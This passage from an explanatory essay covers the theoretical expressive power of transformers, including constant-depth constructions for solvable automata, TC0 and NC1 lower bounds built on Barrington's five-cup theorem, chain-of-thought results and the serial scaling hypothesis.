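Sanford and colleagues connect these results to massively parallel computation, a theoretical model of how data centres spread a task over many machines. Each machine can store only a small part of the input. In every round, it can perform any computation on the data in its memory, then exchange a limited amount of data with other machines. An algorithm's complexity is the number of rounds it takes.

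A transformer layer works much like such a round. Each position acts as a machine, the MLP does the local work, and attention delivers the messages. Sanford and colleagues prove that a transformer with R + 1 layers can run any algorithm that takes R rounds. The transformer's width (the length of its vectors) grows roughly with the fourth power of each machine's memory, so the result is useful only if that memory is smaller than about the fourth root of the input length. Conversely, about N² machines can simulate a transformer on N tokens, with a constant number of rounds per layer, as long as the transformer's width grows no faster than N raised to some fixed power below 1.

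The first of these results turns existing parallel algorithms into transformers. One such transformer finds the connected parts of a graph in a number of layers proportional to log D, where D is the greatest distance between two vertices in the same part. A graph with millions of vertices may need few layers if D is small. The input is a list of edges, without the n³ padding tokens of Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, but the transformer's vectors have to grow, though slowly, with the size of the graph.

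The second result gives evidence that the logarithm is necessary, based on the one-versus-two-cycle conjecture. The conjecture is that any massively parallel algorithm needs at least on the order of log N rounds to tell a single ring of N vertices from two separate rings of N/2 vertices each, if each machine's memory is smaller than the input by a fixed power of N. Small neighbourhoods look the same in both graphs because every vertex has exactly two neighbours. The conjecture is unproven, but researchers commonly use it to derive other lower bounds.

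If the conjecture holds, a transformer needs depth at least proportional to log k to solve the k-hop task, so no method could improve on doubling by more than a constant factor. The bound applies when k grows as a fixed power of the text length, with an exponent of at most 1/2, and when the vector length times the number of heads grows no faster than k raised to some fixed power below 1. It does not rule out a shallower network that is wide enough to break the second condition.

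## Counting and resetting: constant depth

A scan takes seven rounds to follow a light switch through 100 inputs, but one transformer layer is enough for a sequence of any length. Only the number of flips matters, so attention can count them and the MLP can check whether the count is odd. Liu and colleagues show that many other finite machines also have constant-depth solutions, which they build from a counter and a memory.

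### A counter in one layer

An even average gives 0.6 for six flips after 10 inputs and 0.075 after 80. The MLP uses the same weights at every position, so the construction has to represent a given count the same way at each one.

Liu and colleagues add a padding token at the start of the sequence to absorb some of the attention. At position t, in a sequence of length T, the padding token has a score of log(2T − t) and each of the t inputs so far has a score of 0. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, which are 2T − t for the padding and 1 for each input. These add up to 2T, so every input gets a weight of 1/(2T), and the output is

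(σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σ_t) / 2T.

With T = 100, six flips now give 6/200 = 0.03 at position 10 and at position 80.

The MLP then has to turn the count into "odd" or "even", which it does by storing an answer for every possible count. Four units produce a bump that equals 1 near one count and 0 at all the others. The next layer of the MLP multiplies each bump by the right answer and adds up the results. For a counter that returns to zero after n steps, the construction needs up to 4nT units, or 800 for the light switch at length 100. A periodic activation function, such as a sine, would remove the dependence on T, but standard transformers don't use one.

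One layer can run several counters in parallel, each with its own attention head. Such a layer can therefore simulate any reversible machine in which the order of the inputs doesn't matter, because every such machine is equivalent to a set of independent counters.

### A memory in one layer

The flip-flop needs hard attention, because only the most recent input that set the bit matters. The construction gives position j the score

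c · (j/T − p_j),

where p_j is 1 if input j leaves the bit alone and 0 if it sets the bit. Every input that sets the bit scores above zero, every other input scores zero or less, and among those that set it, later ones score higher.

The constant c controls how sharply attention concentrates on the top score. Liu and colleagues set it to T · log(16|Q|T), where |Q| is the number of states. For one bit and 100 inputs, the position that last set the bit then gets at least 3,200 times the weight of any other position. The head's output is therefore close to that position's value, and the MLP rounds away the small error. If no input has set the bit yet, every position supplies the starting value, so the average is the starting value.

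The same layer works for a memory with more than two values. The MLP needs 4|Q| units, or eight for a single bit, regardless of the sequence length T, but the attention weights have to grow with T.

Some machines need both counting and resetting. Suppose the light switch gets a third input, "off", that turns the light off whether or not it was on. Only the flips since the last "off" now matter. A network can count all the flips and then subtract the count at the last "off". The sequence flip, flip, flip, off, flip, flip has five flips in total and three before the "off", which leaves two, so the light is off. This takes three layers: one to count, one to find the last "off" and copy the count from there, and one to compare the two counts.

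### Building larger machines from counters and memories

The switch with an "off" input is a permutation-reset machine, meaning that each input either rearranges the states reversibly, as a flip does, or sends every state to the same one, as "off" does. Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that a chain of permutation-reset machines can simulate any finite semiautomaton.

The chain is called a cascade product. The first machine receives the original inputs. Each later machine receives an input that depends on the original input and on the states of the machines before it:

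input to machine i = φ_i(state of machine 1, …, state of machine i − 1, σ).

For example, two light switches can count from 0 to 3 and start again. The first switch flips at every tick. The second flips only if the first was on just before the tick, like a carry in binary addition. The pair goes through off-off, on-off, off-on and on-on, then returns to off-off.

A cascade suits a transformer because the second machine never affects the first, so the network can compute the first machine's state at every position in parallel before starting on the second. Residual connections keep those states available, and an MLP uses them to compute the second machine's inputs.

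For a semiautomaton with |Q| states, the cascade contains at most 2^|Q| machines, each with at most |Q| states. The machines form at most |Q| levels. Those on one level depend only on earlier levels, so they can run at the same time. Constant depth is possible because the number of levels does not depend on the length of the input.

Liu and colleagues compare the theorem to the factorization of whole numbers into primes. The theorem's main practical limitation is that someone still has to search for the right cascade, just as someone has to search for the prime factors of a large number even when they are known to exist.

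### What "solvable" means

A one-layer memory can handle the resets in each permutation-reset machine. The reversible part is harder, and whether it fits into constant depth depends on whether it breaks down into counters.

To extract a counter from a reversible machine, one looks for a quantity that each input changes by the same amount in every state. The quantity may wrap around, as an odd-or-even count does. The combined moves that leave it unchanged form a smaller reversible machine, in which one can look for another counter. If this can continue until nothing is left, the original reversible machine is solvable. A semiautomaton is solvable if all the reversible parts of its cascade are.

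Four cups can be shuffled in 24 ways. Tracking whether the number of swaps is odd or even leaves 12 shuffles to tell apart. A three-valued counter reduces these to four, which two independent two-valued counters can track. The counter sizes account for all the shuffles, since 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24. With five cups, the odd-or-even count reduces 120 shuffles to 60, but no counter can reduce those 60 further, so this method fails.

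### The triangle

A triangle that can be rotated and flipped is one of the smallest machines in which one counter must control another. Its corners A, B and C start at the top, right and left. The move r turns the triangle clockwise by a third of a turn, and the move f swaps the corners at the right and left. The triangle has six possible positions.

The order of the moves matters. From ABC (listing the top, right and left corners), r followed by f gives CBA, while f followed by r gives BAC. Counting the rotations and flips separately is therefore not enough.

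However, a flip reverses the effect of the rotations that follow it. Reading moves from left to right, this rule is

fr = r⁻¹f,

where r⁻¹ is a turn in the opposite direction. Using the rule repeatedly, one can shift every flip to the end of a sequence, as long as each rotation changes sign once for every flip that came before it. Take the sequence r f r r f r. Shifting the first flip past two rotations gives r r⁻¹ r⁻¹ f f r. The two flips now cancel, leaving r r⁻¹ r⁻¹ r, which has no overall effect.

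A network can find the sign of each rotation without rewriting the sequence. The sign is +1 if the number of earlier flips is even and −1 if it is odd.

| Move | Earlier flips | Value | Running sum, modulo 3 | Position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0 | +1 | 1 | CAB |
| f | 0 | – | 1 | CBA |
| r | 1 | −1 | 0 | ACB |
| r | 1 | −1 | 2 | BAC |
| f | 1 | – | 2 | BCA |
| r | 2 | +1 | 0 | ABC |

The signed sum is 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0 and the number of flips is even, so the triangle is back where it started. Counting the rotations without their signs gives 4, or 1 modulo 3, which wrongly puts the triangle at CAB. The method also gives every intermediate position by rotating ABC by the running sum, then flipping it if the number of flips so far is odd.

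Liu and colleagues' general construction does this in four layers for a sequence of any length. The first layer counts the flips, the second gives each rotation its sign, the third adds up the signed rotations modulo 3, and the fourth turns the results into a position. The second and fourth layers use only their MLPs. Liu and colleagues illustrate the idea with a car on a circular track, where the input "reverse" changes the direction of every later move.

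The triangle's six positions also correspond to the six orders of three cups. Li and colleagues describe a constant-depth method for three objects that likewise computes, as an intermediate step, whether the overall rearrangement is odd or even.

Adding a counter in this way takes at most three layers, one to count and two to translate between the old inputs and the new ones. Each counter has at least two values, so a solvable reversible machine with |G| possible combined moves contains at most log₂|G| counters, and its shortcut has a depth of at most 3 log₂|G|.

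### The cost of constant depth

Liu and colleagues' Theorem 2 combines these constructions. It guarantees that a transformer can simulate any solvable semiautomaton on sequences of length T with

- depth O(|Q|² log |Q|),
- embedding dimension and attention width 2^O(|Q| log |Q|),
- MLP width |Q|^O(2^|Q|) + 2^O(|Q| log |Q|) · T.

The depth does not depend on T. There are up to |Q| levels, and the reversible part of each may need on the order of |Q| log |Q| layers. The last term of the MLP width contains T because the counters have to store the remainder for every possible sum.

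The first term of the MLP width can be far larger. Between levels, the MLP uses a table with an entry for every possible combination of the earlier machines' states. With up to 2^|Q| machines of up to |Q| states each, there can be |Q|^(2^|Q|) combinations. That is 6,561 for three states, about 4 billion for four, and about 2 × 10²² for five. The scan needs an MLP width of only about |Q|², which is 25 for five states.

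For any one machine, the number of states |Q| is fixed, so the width grows only linearly with T and the solution's size is polynomial in T. But the size is not polynomial in |Q|. The theorem shows that constant depth is possible for every solvable machine, but not that it is practical for machines with more than a few states.

Even if we ignore width, the general bound rarely saves layers. The table compares it with the scan, using Liu and colleagues' idealized transformers for both. The last column gives the longest sequence the scan can handle with the same number of layers, so constant depth saves layers only on sequences longer than that.

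| Machine | Constant-depth layers | Length a scan handles with as many layers |
|---|---|---|
| Light switch, or one-bit memory | 1 | 2 |
| Light switch with "off" | 3 | 8 |
| Triangle, or three cups | 4 | 16 |
| Four cups | 7 | 128 |
| Any solvable machine with 2 states (general bound) | 26 | 67 million |
| Any solvable machine with 3 states (general bound) | 63 | about 9 × 10¹⁸ |

Constant depth reduces the number of layers for the first four rows, where someone has found a short cascade. For an arbitrary solvable machine, the theorem guarantees a reduction only on sequences much longer than any model processes. The general bounds are upper limits, and a particular machine may need much less. For example, the two-state light switch with "off" needs 3 layers, while the general bound is 26.

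The saving in width can matter more than the saving in depth when a machine consists of many small parts. For the program with 20 yes-or-no variables, the general scan would need about 10¹² units in each layer. But if each instruction flips one variable or sets it to a fixed value, every variable is a switch with resets. Twenty small networks running in parallel can then track them all in three layers, with an MLP width of about 16,000 for 100 instructions. This fails if instructions can copy one variable to another, because the variables are then no longer independent.

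To stay small, a shallow network also needs the right kind of operations. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) studied two-layer networks without attention that receive k reversible moves at once and must output their combined effect. The triangle is one of their examples. To learn the task perfectly, these networks need a width on the order of 2^k, about 1,000 for 10 moves and 10³⁰ for 100. Deeper networks can avoid this by combining moves in pairs, as the scan does. The result is for networks in which each hidden unit applies a polynomial to a weighted sum of the inputs and training starts from weights close to zero. It does not hold for all shallow networks, as the threshold circuit for parity shows.

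### A walk between two walls

Some machines have much shallower solutions than the Krohn-Rhodes method would give. One such machine is a walk along a line with a wall at each end, where the input "left" or "right" moves the walker one place unless a wall is in the way. A volume control behaves the same way, because pressing "down" at zero does nothing.

Without walls, the walker's place would be the number of right moves minus the number of left moves. With walls, blocked moves must be left out of the count, and finding them seems to require following the walk step by step. The general bound from Theorem 2 is 124 layers for only four places, but the construction in Liu and colleagues' Theorem 3 uses two layers for any number of places and any sequence length.

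The method finds the last time the walker was certainly at a wall, then adds up the moves since then. Suppose the positions run from 0 to 3 and the walker starts at 0.

| Move number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | R | R | R | R | L | L | L | L | L | R |
| Sum ignoring walls | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Actual place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

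The algorithm has four steps:

1. Compute the running sum of the moves, ignoring the walls.
2. Go back from the end until the sums include as many different values as there are places. Here that means four values, so the stretch runs back to move 6 and contains 2, 1, 0 and −1.
3. Find when the sum was last at its highest and last at its lowest in that stretch, and take the later of the two. If it is the lowest point, the walker was at the left wall at that moment, and if it is the highest, the walker was at the right wall. Here the highest point is at move 6 and the lowest is at move 9, so the walker was at 0 after move 9.
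4. Add the change in the sum since then. The sum rose from −1 to 0, so the walker is now at 1.

We can see why step 3 works by imagining a second walker who makes the same moves but is at the right wall, place 3, after move 6. From move 6 to move 9, the sum falls by three and always stays between its values at those two moves, so this walker reaches the left wall, place 0, after move 9 without being blocked. The real walker is at place 3 or to its left after move 6. Two walkers who make the same moves can meet at a wall but never pass each other, so the real walker must also be at 0 after move 9. The same argument works in reverse when the highest point comes later.

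Early in a walk, the sums may not include enough different values, so the construction adds left moves before the start. These moves have no effect on a walker who is already at 0.

In the transformer, the first layer's attention computes the running sums as for the light switch. Its MLP turns each sum into a point on a circle, so that the next layer can compare sums by comparing angles. The second layer has seven heads, one for each difference from −3 to 3. Each head looks for the most recent position where the sum differed from the current one by that amount. This is much like the memory lookup, except that the value to look for depends on the current position.

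The second layer's MLP then selects among several ranges of four neighbouring sums. At move 10, the sum is 0. The range from −1 to 2 goes back to move 6, and the range from 0 to 3 goes back to move 5. The MLP selects the range that goes back the fewest moves, finds which end of that range came later, and computes the walker's position.

Choosing the range requires finding the smallest of several numbers. The two-layer result with modest width assumes max-pooling, which picks the largest of a group of numbers in one step (or the smallest, if their signs are reversed). Standard transformer MLPs don't include max-pooling. Without it, the network still has two attention layers, but the second MLP needs either width that grows exponentially with the number of places or extra depth that grows with the logarithm of that number. The first MLP's width also grows with T, unless it can use a sine function.

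A two-dimensional grid with walls needs no more layers, because the network can track the horizontal and vertical moves separately and in parallel.

### Matching brackets

Bracket matching has a similar two-layer solution when the nesting depth is limited. To continue a string such as "( [ ] ", a model has to identify which closing bracket is allowed next. The usual method is to keep a stack of open brackets, adding each new one to the top and removing it when it closes. With two kinds of bracket and at most four levels of nesting, the stack has 31 possible states.

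Liu and colleagues describe a two-layer construction that Yao and colleagues published in 2021. The first layer computes the nesting depth at every position by adding 1 for each opening bracket and subtracting 1 for each closing bracket. The second layer finds the most recent opening bracket at the current depth. In the example, the depths are 1, 2 and 1, so that is the round bracket at the start, and the next closing bracket must be round. Valid strings never close a bracket that isn't open, so the count needs no correction for walls.

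By contrast, Liu and colleagues say that their general method, applied to this problem, would give a depth that grows exponentially with the nesting limit. They leave open which other natural machines have solutions whose depth doesn't depend on input length or the number of states.

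## Tasks that resist shallow solutions

Nobody has found a transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomial width that can track five cups through a sequence of shuffles of any length. There probably isn't one, because if one existed, this task and every other problem in NC1 would be in TC0.

### From layers to threshold gates

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that a threshold circuit can imitate a transformer layer by layer. They assume "log precision", meaning that for a text of n tokens, each position's vector has at most c · log₂ n bits for some constant c. Ten bits can identify any of 1,024 positions, but a vector this small can't hold the whole of a long text.

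A vector with c · log₂ n bits can take only n^c values, so a lookup table for it has polynomial size. A circuit can therefore compute any function of the vector with three levels of gates: NOT gates, then an AND gate for each possible value, then an OR gate for each output bit. The same method works for a pair of vectors, with a larger table.

Only the sums in attention involve too many bits for a table, because they run over all n positions. Threshold gates can add n such numbers, with rounding, in some constant depth s. One transformer layer then takes

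- 3 levels of gates to compute the attention scores,
- s levels to add up the scores,
- 3 levels to turn each score into a weight and multiply it by its vector,
- s levels to add up the weighted vectors,
- 3 levels for the MLP and everything else.

Three more levels at the start encode the tokens and their positions, so a transformer with L layers becomes a circuit of depth

3 + (9 + 2s) · L.

For 32 layers, this is 291 + 64s, whether the text has a hundred tokens or a billion.

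Merrill and Sabharwal also prove a stricter version, in which one program with very little memory must be able to generate the circuits for every input length. Without this requirement, a family of circuits can have an unrelated circuit for each length. Such families can "solve" problems that no computer program can, because a designer could build in the right answer for each length. The requirement makes it possible to compare transformers directly with ordinary algorithms and classes such as P.

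The proof uses little about transformers except that they process all positions in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore speculate that any architecture that is equally easy to run in parallel will have similar limits.

### Computing with five cups

A theorem that David Barrington published in 1986 links the cups to the rest of NC1. It shows how to translate any circuit of logarithmic depth with two-input gates into a sequence of shuffles of five cups, where each shuffle depends on just one input bit. The cups end in their starting order if the circuit outputs 0, and in one particular other order if it outputs 1.

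An AND gate takes four moves. Let a be the shuffle 23451 and b the shuffle 31524, with reverses a⁻¹ = 51234 and b⁻¹ = 24153. The sequence is a, b, a⁻¹, b⁻¹. We make moves a and a⁻¹ only if the first bit is 1, and moves b and b⁻¹ only if the second bit is 1.

| First bit | Second bit | Moves | ABCDE becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | none | ABCDE |
| 1 | 0 | a, a⁻¹ | ABCDE |
| 0 | 1 | b, b⁻¹ | ABCDE |
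| 1 | 1 | a, b, a⁻¹, b⁻¹ | DCAEB |

If either bit is 0, the remaining moves cancel, but if both are 1, they don't, because the order of the shuffles matters. This combination, a b a⁻¹ b⁻¹, is called a commutator.

Gates can feed into other gates because the combined shuffle, 35214, is of the same type as a and b. Repeating any of the three moves each cup through all five places before returning it to its own. Renaming the places turns any shuffle of this type into any other, so the output of one AND gate can serve as a or b in the next. To use a gate's output as a, we replace the single move a with the gate's whole sequence of shuffles, and a⁻¹ with the same sequence run backwards. A NOT gate takes one extra fixed shuffle, which we can merge into the last one, and an OR gate can be built from AND and NOT gates.

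Each level of gates multiplies the number of shuffles by at most four, so a circuit of depth log₂ n becomes at most n² shuffles, or about a million for 1,024 inputs. Because this number is polynomial in n, a constant-depth method for tracking the cups would give a constant-depth method for the whole circuit.

The same trick fails with four cups. The commutators of the 24 shuffles all lie among the 12 even ones, and the commutators of those 12 lie among four shuffles whose order doesn't matter. So at the third level of AND gates, the moves always cancel and the cups return to their starting order whatever the inputs. These steps from 24 to 12 to 4 are the same ones used to break the four-cup machine down into counters. With five cups, the commutators of the 60 even shuffles generate all 60 again, so the construction can continue to any depth.

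Liu and colleagues apply this to transformers in their Theorem 4. Unless TC0 = NC1, for any non-solvable semiautomaton and large enough T, no transformer can simulate the semiautomaton on sequences of length T with depth independent of T, width polynomial in T and O(log T)-bit numbers. They also give a constant-depth construction for solvable semiautomata, so if TC0 is smaller than NC1, the semiautomata with constant-depth shortcuts are exactly the solvable ones.

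Five states are enough for a non-solvable semiautomaton, although the paper says the smallest has 60. Sixty is the number of elements in A₅, the smallest non-solvable group, which a five-state semiautomaton can generate. Its state can be the place of one cup, and each input can be an even shuffle of the five places. Tracking even one cup is as hard as any problem in NC1, because the shuffle that represents a 1 moves every cup. A scan over 60 states needs an MLP 144 times as wide as a scan over five.

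### Problems beyond logarithmic depth

Logarithmic depth is enough for the five cups, but probably not for some other problems that an ordinary computer solves quickly. The class NC contains the problems that polynomial-size circuits can solve in polylogarithmic depth, meaning at most some fixed power of log n. Most researchers believe NC is smaller than P, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time. A problem in P is P-complete if every other problem in P can be translated into it with little computation. If any P-complete problem were in NC, all of P would be too.

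| Problems | Depth that suffices | When less would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Solvable automata, such as the light switch and four cups | constant | – |
| All finite automata, including five cups | logarithmic | constant depth, if TC0 = NC1 |
| Connectivity in graphs with one-way edges | logarithmic | constant depth, if TC0 = NL |
| P-complete problems, such as circuit evaluation | polynomial | polylogarithmic depth, if NC = P |

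In circuit evaluation, the input describes a circuit and the bits on its input wires, and the task is to find the output. Working through the gates in order is easy, but there is no obvious way to start in the middle, which is possible with the cups because any 50 shuffles combine into a single shuffle. What 50 gates do depends on all the earlier results they use, so a general description of their effect may have to cover every combination of those results.

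Horn satisfiability shows how small a change can move a problem from one level to the next. The problem is to decide whether a set of facts and rules such as "if A and B, then C" is free of contradiction. If every rule has only one condition, as in "if A, then B", two rules combine into another rule of the same form. The chains of inference are then paths in a graph, so logarithmic depth is enough. With two conditions, the combined rules keep growing. For example, "if A and B, then C" and "if C and D, then E" combine into "if A and B and D, then E". Allowing two conditions makes the problem P-complete.

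Merrill and Sabharwal's 2025 paper lists both problems among those that even a transformer of polylogarithmic depth cannot solve unless NC = P. It also lists linear equalities, the task of finding numbers x that satisfy Ax = b for a given matrix A and vector b. The P-complete version requires the numbers in x to be non-negative. Without that condition, known parallel methods solve the problem in polylogarithmic depth.

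The boundaries between the levels are not sharp. Mozer and colleagues credit Merrill and Sabharwal with proving that log n layers are both necessary and sufficient for finite automata. The proof shows that log n layers suffice, but the only evidence that they are necessary is that no constant number is enough if TC0 is smaller than NC1. Depths between constant and log n therefore remain possible. For example, a network that combined three blocks of shuffles per round instead of two would need five rounds for 100 shuffles instead of seven, using a table of 120³ entries, or about 1.7 million. With polynomial width, a network can combine a number of blocks proportional to log n at a time, which reduces the rounds to about log n / log log n.

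P-complete problems can also have shortcuts, in the sense that depth can grow more slowly than the number of steps. In the cellular automaton Rule 110, each cell in a row updates at every step based on its own value and those of its two neighbours. Predicting a cell's value after N steps is P-complete. But a cell's value after five steps depends on only 11 cells, so a table with 2,048 entries can replace five steps. A network could cover 1,024 steps in 205 rounds this way. For longer runs, a table of polynomial size can cover a number of steps proportional to log N, so the depth grows like N / log N. If NC is smaller than P, P-completeness rules out reducing the computation to a handful of rounds.

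### Width and written steps as substitutes for depth

For the five cups and graph connectivity, Merrill and Sabharwal compare three ways of giving a transformer more computation as the input length n grows. A depth proportional to log n is enough. If depth stays fixed, width has to grow faster than any polynomial. If depth and width both stay fixed and the model writes a chain of thought, the number of steps has to grow faster than log n. The last two results assume that these problems lie outside TC0.

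Logarithmically many written steps add so little because a model could write only polynomially many different texts of that length. With a vocabulary of two tokens and an input of length n = 1,024, a chain of log₂ n = 10 tokens has only 1,024 possible versions. A shallow circuit can check all of them in parallel and pick the one in which every token is what the model would have written at that point. The theory also holds for a larger fixed vocabulary, since the number of versions is still polynomial in n. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible chains of ten tokens, far too many to check in practice. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that ten written tokens are useless to a real model.

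Longer chains of thought add far more computational power. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a constant-depth transformer that writes T intermediate tokens can compute anything a circuit with T gates can. Its vectors only need a length proportional to log n, where n is the input length, and each number in them only needs a constant number of bits. Roughly, the transformer computes one gate at a time, writes the result as a token, and looks it up when a later gate needs it.

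With polynomially many written steps, a transformer can therefore solve every problem that has polynomial-size circuits. This class, called P/poly, contains all of P, including circuit evaluation and Horn satisfiability, which a polylogarithmic number of layers probably cannot solve. For the five cups and every other finite automaton, a number of steps proportional to the input length is enough. The model then needs no extra layers, but the number of tokens may have to grow much faster than the number of layers would.

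Li, Liu and colleagues also trained small transformers on four tasks. One was modular addition, which is in TC0, and a single layer was enough for its simplest case, parity. The others were combining permutations, repeated squaring and circuit evaluation, which researchers believe are all outside TC0. On these three tasks, the networks needed many layers or failed unless they wrote out intermediate steps, which let them succeed with only a few layers.

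P/poly allows a different circuit for each input length, so the network in the theorem can also differ for each length. Like the results on logarithmic depth, the theorem shows that suitable weights exist, not that training finds them.

### What a worst-case bound claims

By Theorem 4, if TC0 is smaller than NC1, then for any fixed depth and any polynomial limit on width, there is a length beyond which every such transformer tracking five cups gets at least one sequence wrong. This is much narrower than the claim that transformers cannot track five cups.

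The bound concerns exact answers, so it does not rule out a network that is right on all but a few sequences, or one that gets close enough when a task allows approximate answers. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* notes that some of these limits extend to approximate solutions, but only where someone has separately proved that approximation is hard too.

It also covers every possible input, so the sequences that defeat a shallow network might be ones that nobody would ever enter. For the five cups, though, He and colleagues showed that under the same assumption, shallow circuits do hardly better than guessing on long random sequences. Few tasks have a result like that, and real circuits, rule sets and plans may be much easier than the worst cases.

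The length is unbounded, and the theorem does not give the point at which errors begin. They could begin at 200 shuffles or at 10³⁰, depending on the transformer's depth and width.

Most of these bounds depend on an unproved conjecture, which differs by problem. The bound for the cups assumes that TC0 and NC1 differ. For circuit evaluation, a limit on fixed-depth transformers requires only the weaker assumption that TC0 and P differ, while a limit on polylogarithmic depth requires that NC and P differ. For satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true, the bound requires only that TC0 and NP differ. This assumption is even more believable, but satisfiability is less informative about serial steps because its main obstacle is probably the total amount of computation.

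The bound does not limit what a 36-layer model can do with a list of 100 shuffles, because a polynomial limit on width rules out no network at a single length. In Merrill and Sabharwal's construction, 33 layers are enough for yes-or-no questions at this length, and 65 layers are enough for every input up to 32,768 tokens. Experiments would have to determine whether a particular model has weights that do this.

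Developers still use these bounds to choose architectures. *Olmo Hybrid*, by Merrill and colleagues, cites them when it says that transformers cannot "robustly" represent state tracking. The team replaced three quarters of the attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter model with recurrent layers that can track state and still train in parallel. The hybrid matched the original's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, with 49% fewer training tokens. But the paper notes that it isn't obvious why an advantage on formal problems should help on such a test, and the recurrent layers also differ from attention in other ways. The result is a good reason to try such layers, but only weak evidence that the TC0 bound limited the original model.

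### Bounds that need no conjecture

The simplest proven limits on transformers concern a single layer. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proves that one layer cannot reliably compose two functions, such as looking up a person's mother and then that woman's mother, if the functions have more possible inputs than the layer has parameters. The theorem guarantees only some probability of error in such cases.

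Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved the first unconditional bound for transformers with several layers. Their task is a chain of L lookups, each of which depends on the previous result and on part of the question. The prompt gives the lookup tables first, in reverse order of use, and the question last.

This arrangement is designed to prevent shortcuts. In a decoder-only model, the usual type of language model, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. The question comes after the tables, so the positions that hold the tables can't use it to combine lookups in advance. The last positions must do the lookups, and they can make only about one per layer.

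Suppose a transformer has L layers, H attention heads per layer, vectors of length d in each head, and p bits per number. Chen and colleagues prove that it cannot solve the task with L lookups if

H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L)),

where n is the length of the prompt. The number of layers must also be very small compared with n, at most roughly log log n. One more layer makes the task easy, since a transformer with L + 1 layers can solve it at a size that grows only as a power of log n. A single layer can also do it by writing out L steps, which makes this the first proof that chain of thought helps without any complexity conjecture.

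The proof treats each layer as a round of communication in which every position can receive only a limited number of bits. If the heads are small enough, many tables lead to the same messages, so the last position produces the same output for all of these tables even though they require different answers.

The bound is far too weak to apply to real models. For two layers, the exponent is 1/256. With a prompt of a million tokens, the right-hand side is about 1.06, and even a model with one head, vectors of length 1 and two-bit numbers exceeds that. A two-layer transformer with 32 heads, vectors of length 128 and 16-bit numbers has H · d · p = 65,536, so the bound would start to apply only at about 10¹²³³ tokens. The bound does show that depth and size can trade off very steeply.

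The size bound also relies on positions attending only backwards. In an encoder, where every position has access to the whole text, the positions holding the tables can attend to the question and combine lookups in pairs, so the same task takes only O(log L) layers. Chen and colleagues show that a similar size bound for encoders would imply a breakthrough in circuit complexity that researchers have sought for decades, which explains why unconditional results are so rare.

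Li, Liu and colleagues prove another unconditional limit. If every number keeps the same number of bits as the text grows, a fixed-depth transformer can solve only problems in AC0. This class is like TC0 but has only AND, OR and NOT gates, so it contains neither parity nor the five cups problem. The limit comes from rounding. In standard 16-bit arithmetic, for example, 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, so a running count gets stuck. 16-bit arithmetic can still count 100 flips, but at any fixed precision, some sequences will be too long.

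### The serial scaling hypothesis

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) makes the most ambitious case that hard serial problems are not mostly artificial. If they were, these theorems would matter less. The paper defines a problem as inherently serial if no circuit family of polynomial size and polylogarithmic depth solves it, and assumes that some problems in P meet this definition. The five cups problem counts as parallel by this standard, but He and colleagues would call it inherently serial because they compare tasks with constant-depth circuits.

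The hypothesis is that progress on many important problems in reasoning, decision-making and the modelling of physical systems requires more serial computation, and that more parallel computation is not enough. Much of the support comes from systems that can imitate a computer. Rule 110 can run any program, given enough cells and steps. Edward Fredkin and Tommaso Toffoli showed in 1982 that idealized billiard balls bouncing off one another and off walls can do the same. A general method for predicting where the balls will be could therefore predict the result of any computation.

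Liu, Preechakul and colleagues extend the argument to video. A model that tracks every object's position and speed can predict the next frame in one short step. But if the model loses track of a ball that rolls behind a wall, it has to reconstruct everything that has happened to the ball since it was last visible, including any collisions.

They also prove that for certain decision problems, computing even an approximately optimal strategy is inherently serial. This partly answers the objection that approximate solutions would avoid the need for serial computation, though they constructed these problems for the proof. For mathematics, they claim only that seriality is likely. In a school word problem, some quantities depend on earlier ones, and computing them in general resembles evaluating an arithmetic circuit, which is P-complete.

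The paper acknowledges that its arguments concern the worst case, so a parallel method might handle most instances that come up in practice, and an approximate parallel solution may be good enough. It also notes that people can sometimes replace a problem with a coarser one that needs less depth, such as planning a limited number of moves ahead.

The first of these weaknesses is serious for the physical examples. Billiard balls compute only if someone arranges them very precisely, and such an arrangement may never occur in the ordinary collisions that a model predicts. Similarly, a word problem could encode a circuit with thousands of gates, but the problems in GSM8K, the school mathematics test that the paper uses as its example, take between two and eight steps. A model with dozens of layers could have enough depth for all of them. The hardness result applies to problems that grow without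 limit, so it cannot show that these need more than a forward pass.

The experimental evidence, which is closer to practice, favours serial computation over the parallel alternatives tested. On four sets of competition-style mathematics problems, one long chain of reasoning did better than a majority vote among several shorter ones with the same total number of tokens. In a simulated walking task, an eight-layer network with a width of 256 outperformed a four-layer network with a width of 4,096. But voting is a weak form of parallel work, because the separate attempts never share partial results. The walking experiment shows only which network trained better, so it leaves open what the wider one could compute with ideal weights.

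More steps also don't always mean more serial computation. Diffusion models, often used to generate images, start with noise and refine it over many rounds. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues prove that if the network inside such a model is limited to TC0, the whole model is too, even with infinitely many rounds. The extra rounds only bring the output closer to a fixed target, and a constant number of rounds gets close enough. The proof assumes that the network has learned that target well and that the size of the output does not grow with the size of the problem.

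## What trained transformers learn, and where it breaks

The constructions prove that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Liu and colleagues trained transformers on 19 semiautomata, and for each one, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy. Reversible semiautomata in which the order of the inputs matters took more layers to learn, as the theory would suggest.

Training could have failed. Finding a cascade takes a search, and related search problems are PSPACE-hard, which makes a fast general method very unlikely. Training has no special technique for such problems and only adjusts the weights in many small steps, each meant to reduce the error on a batch of examples.

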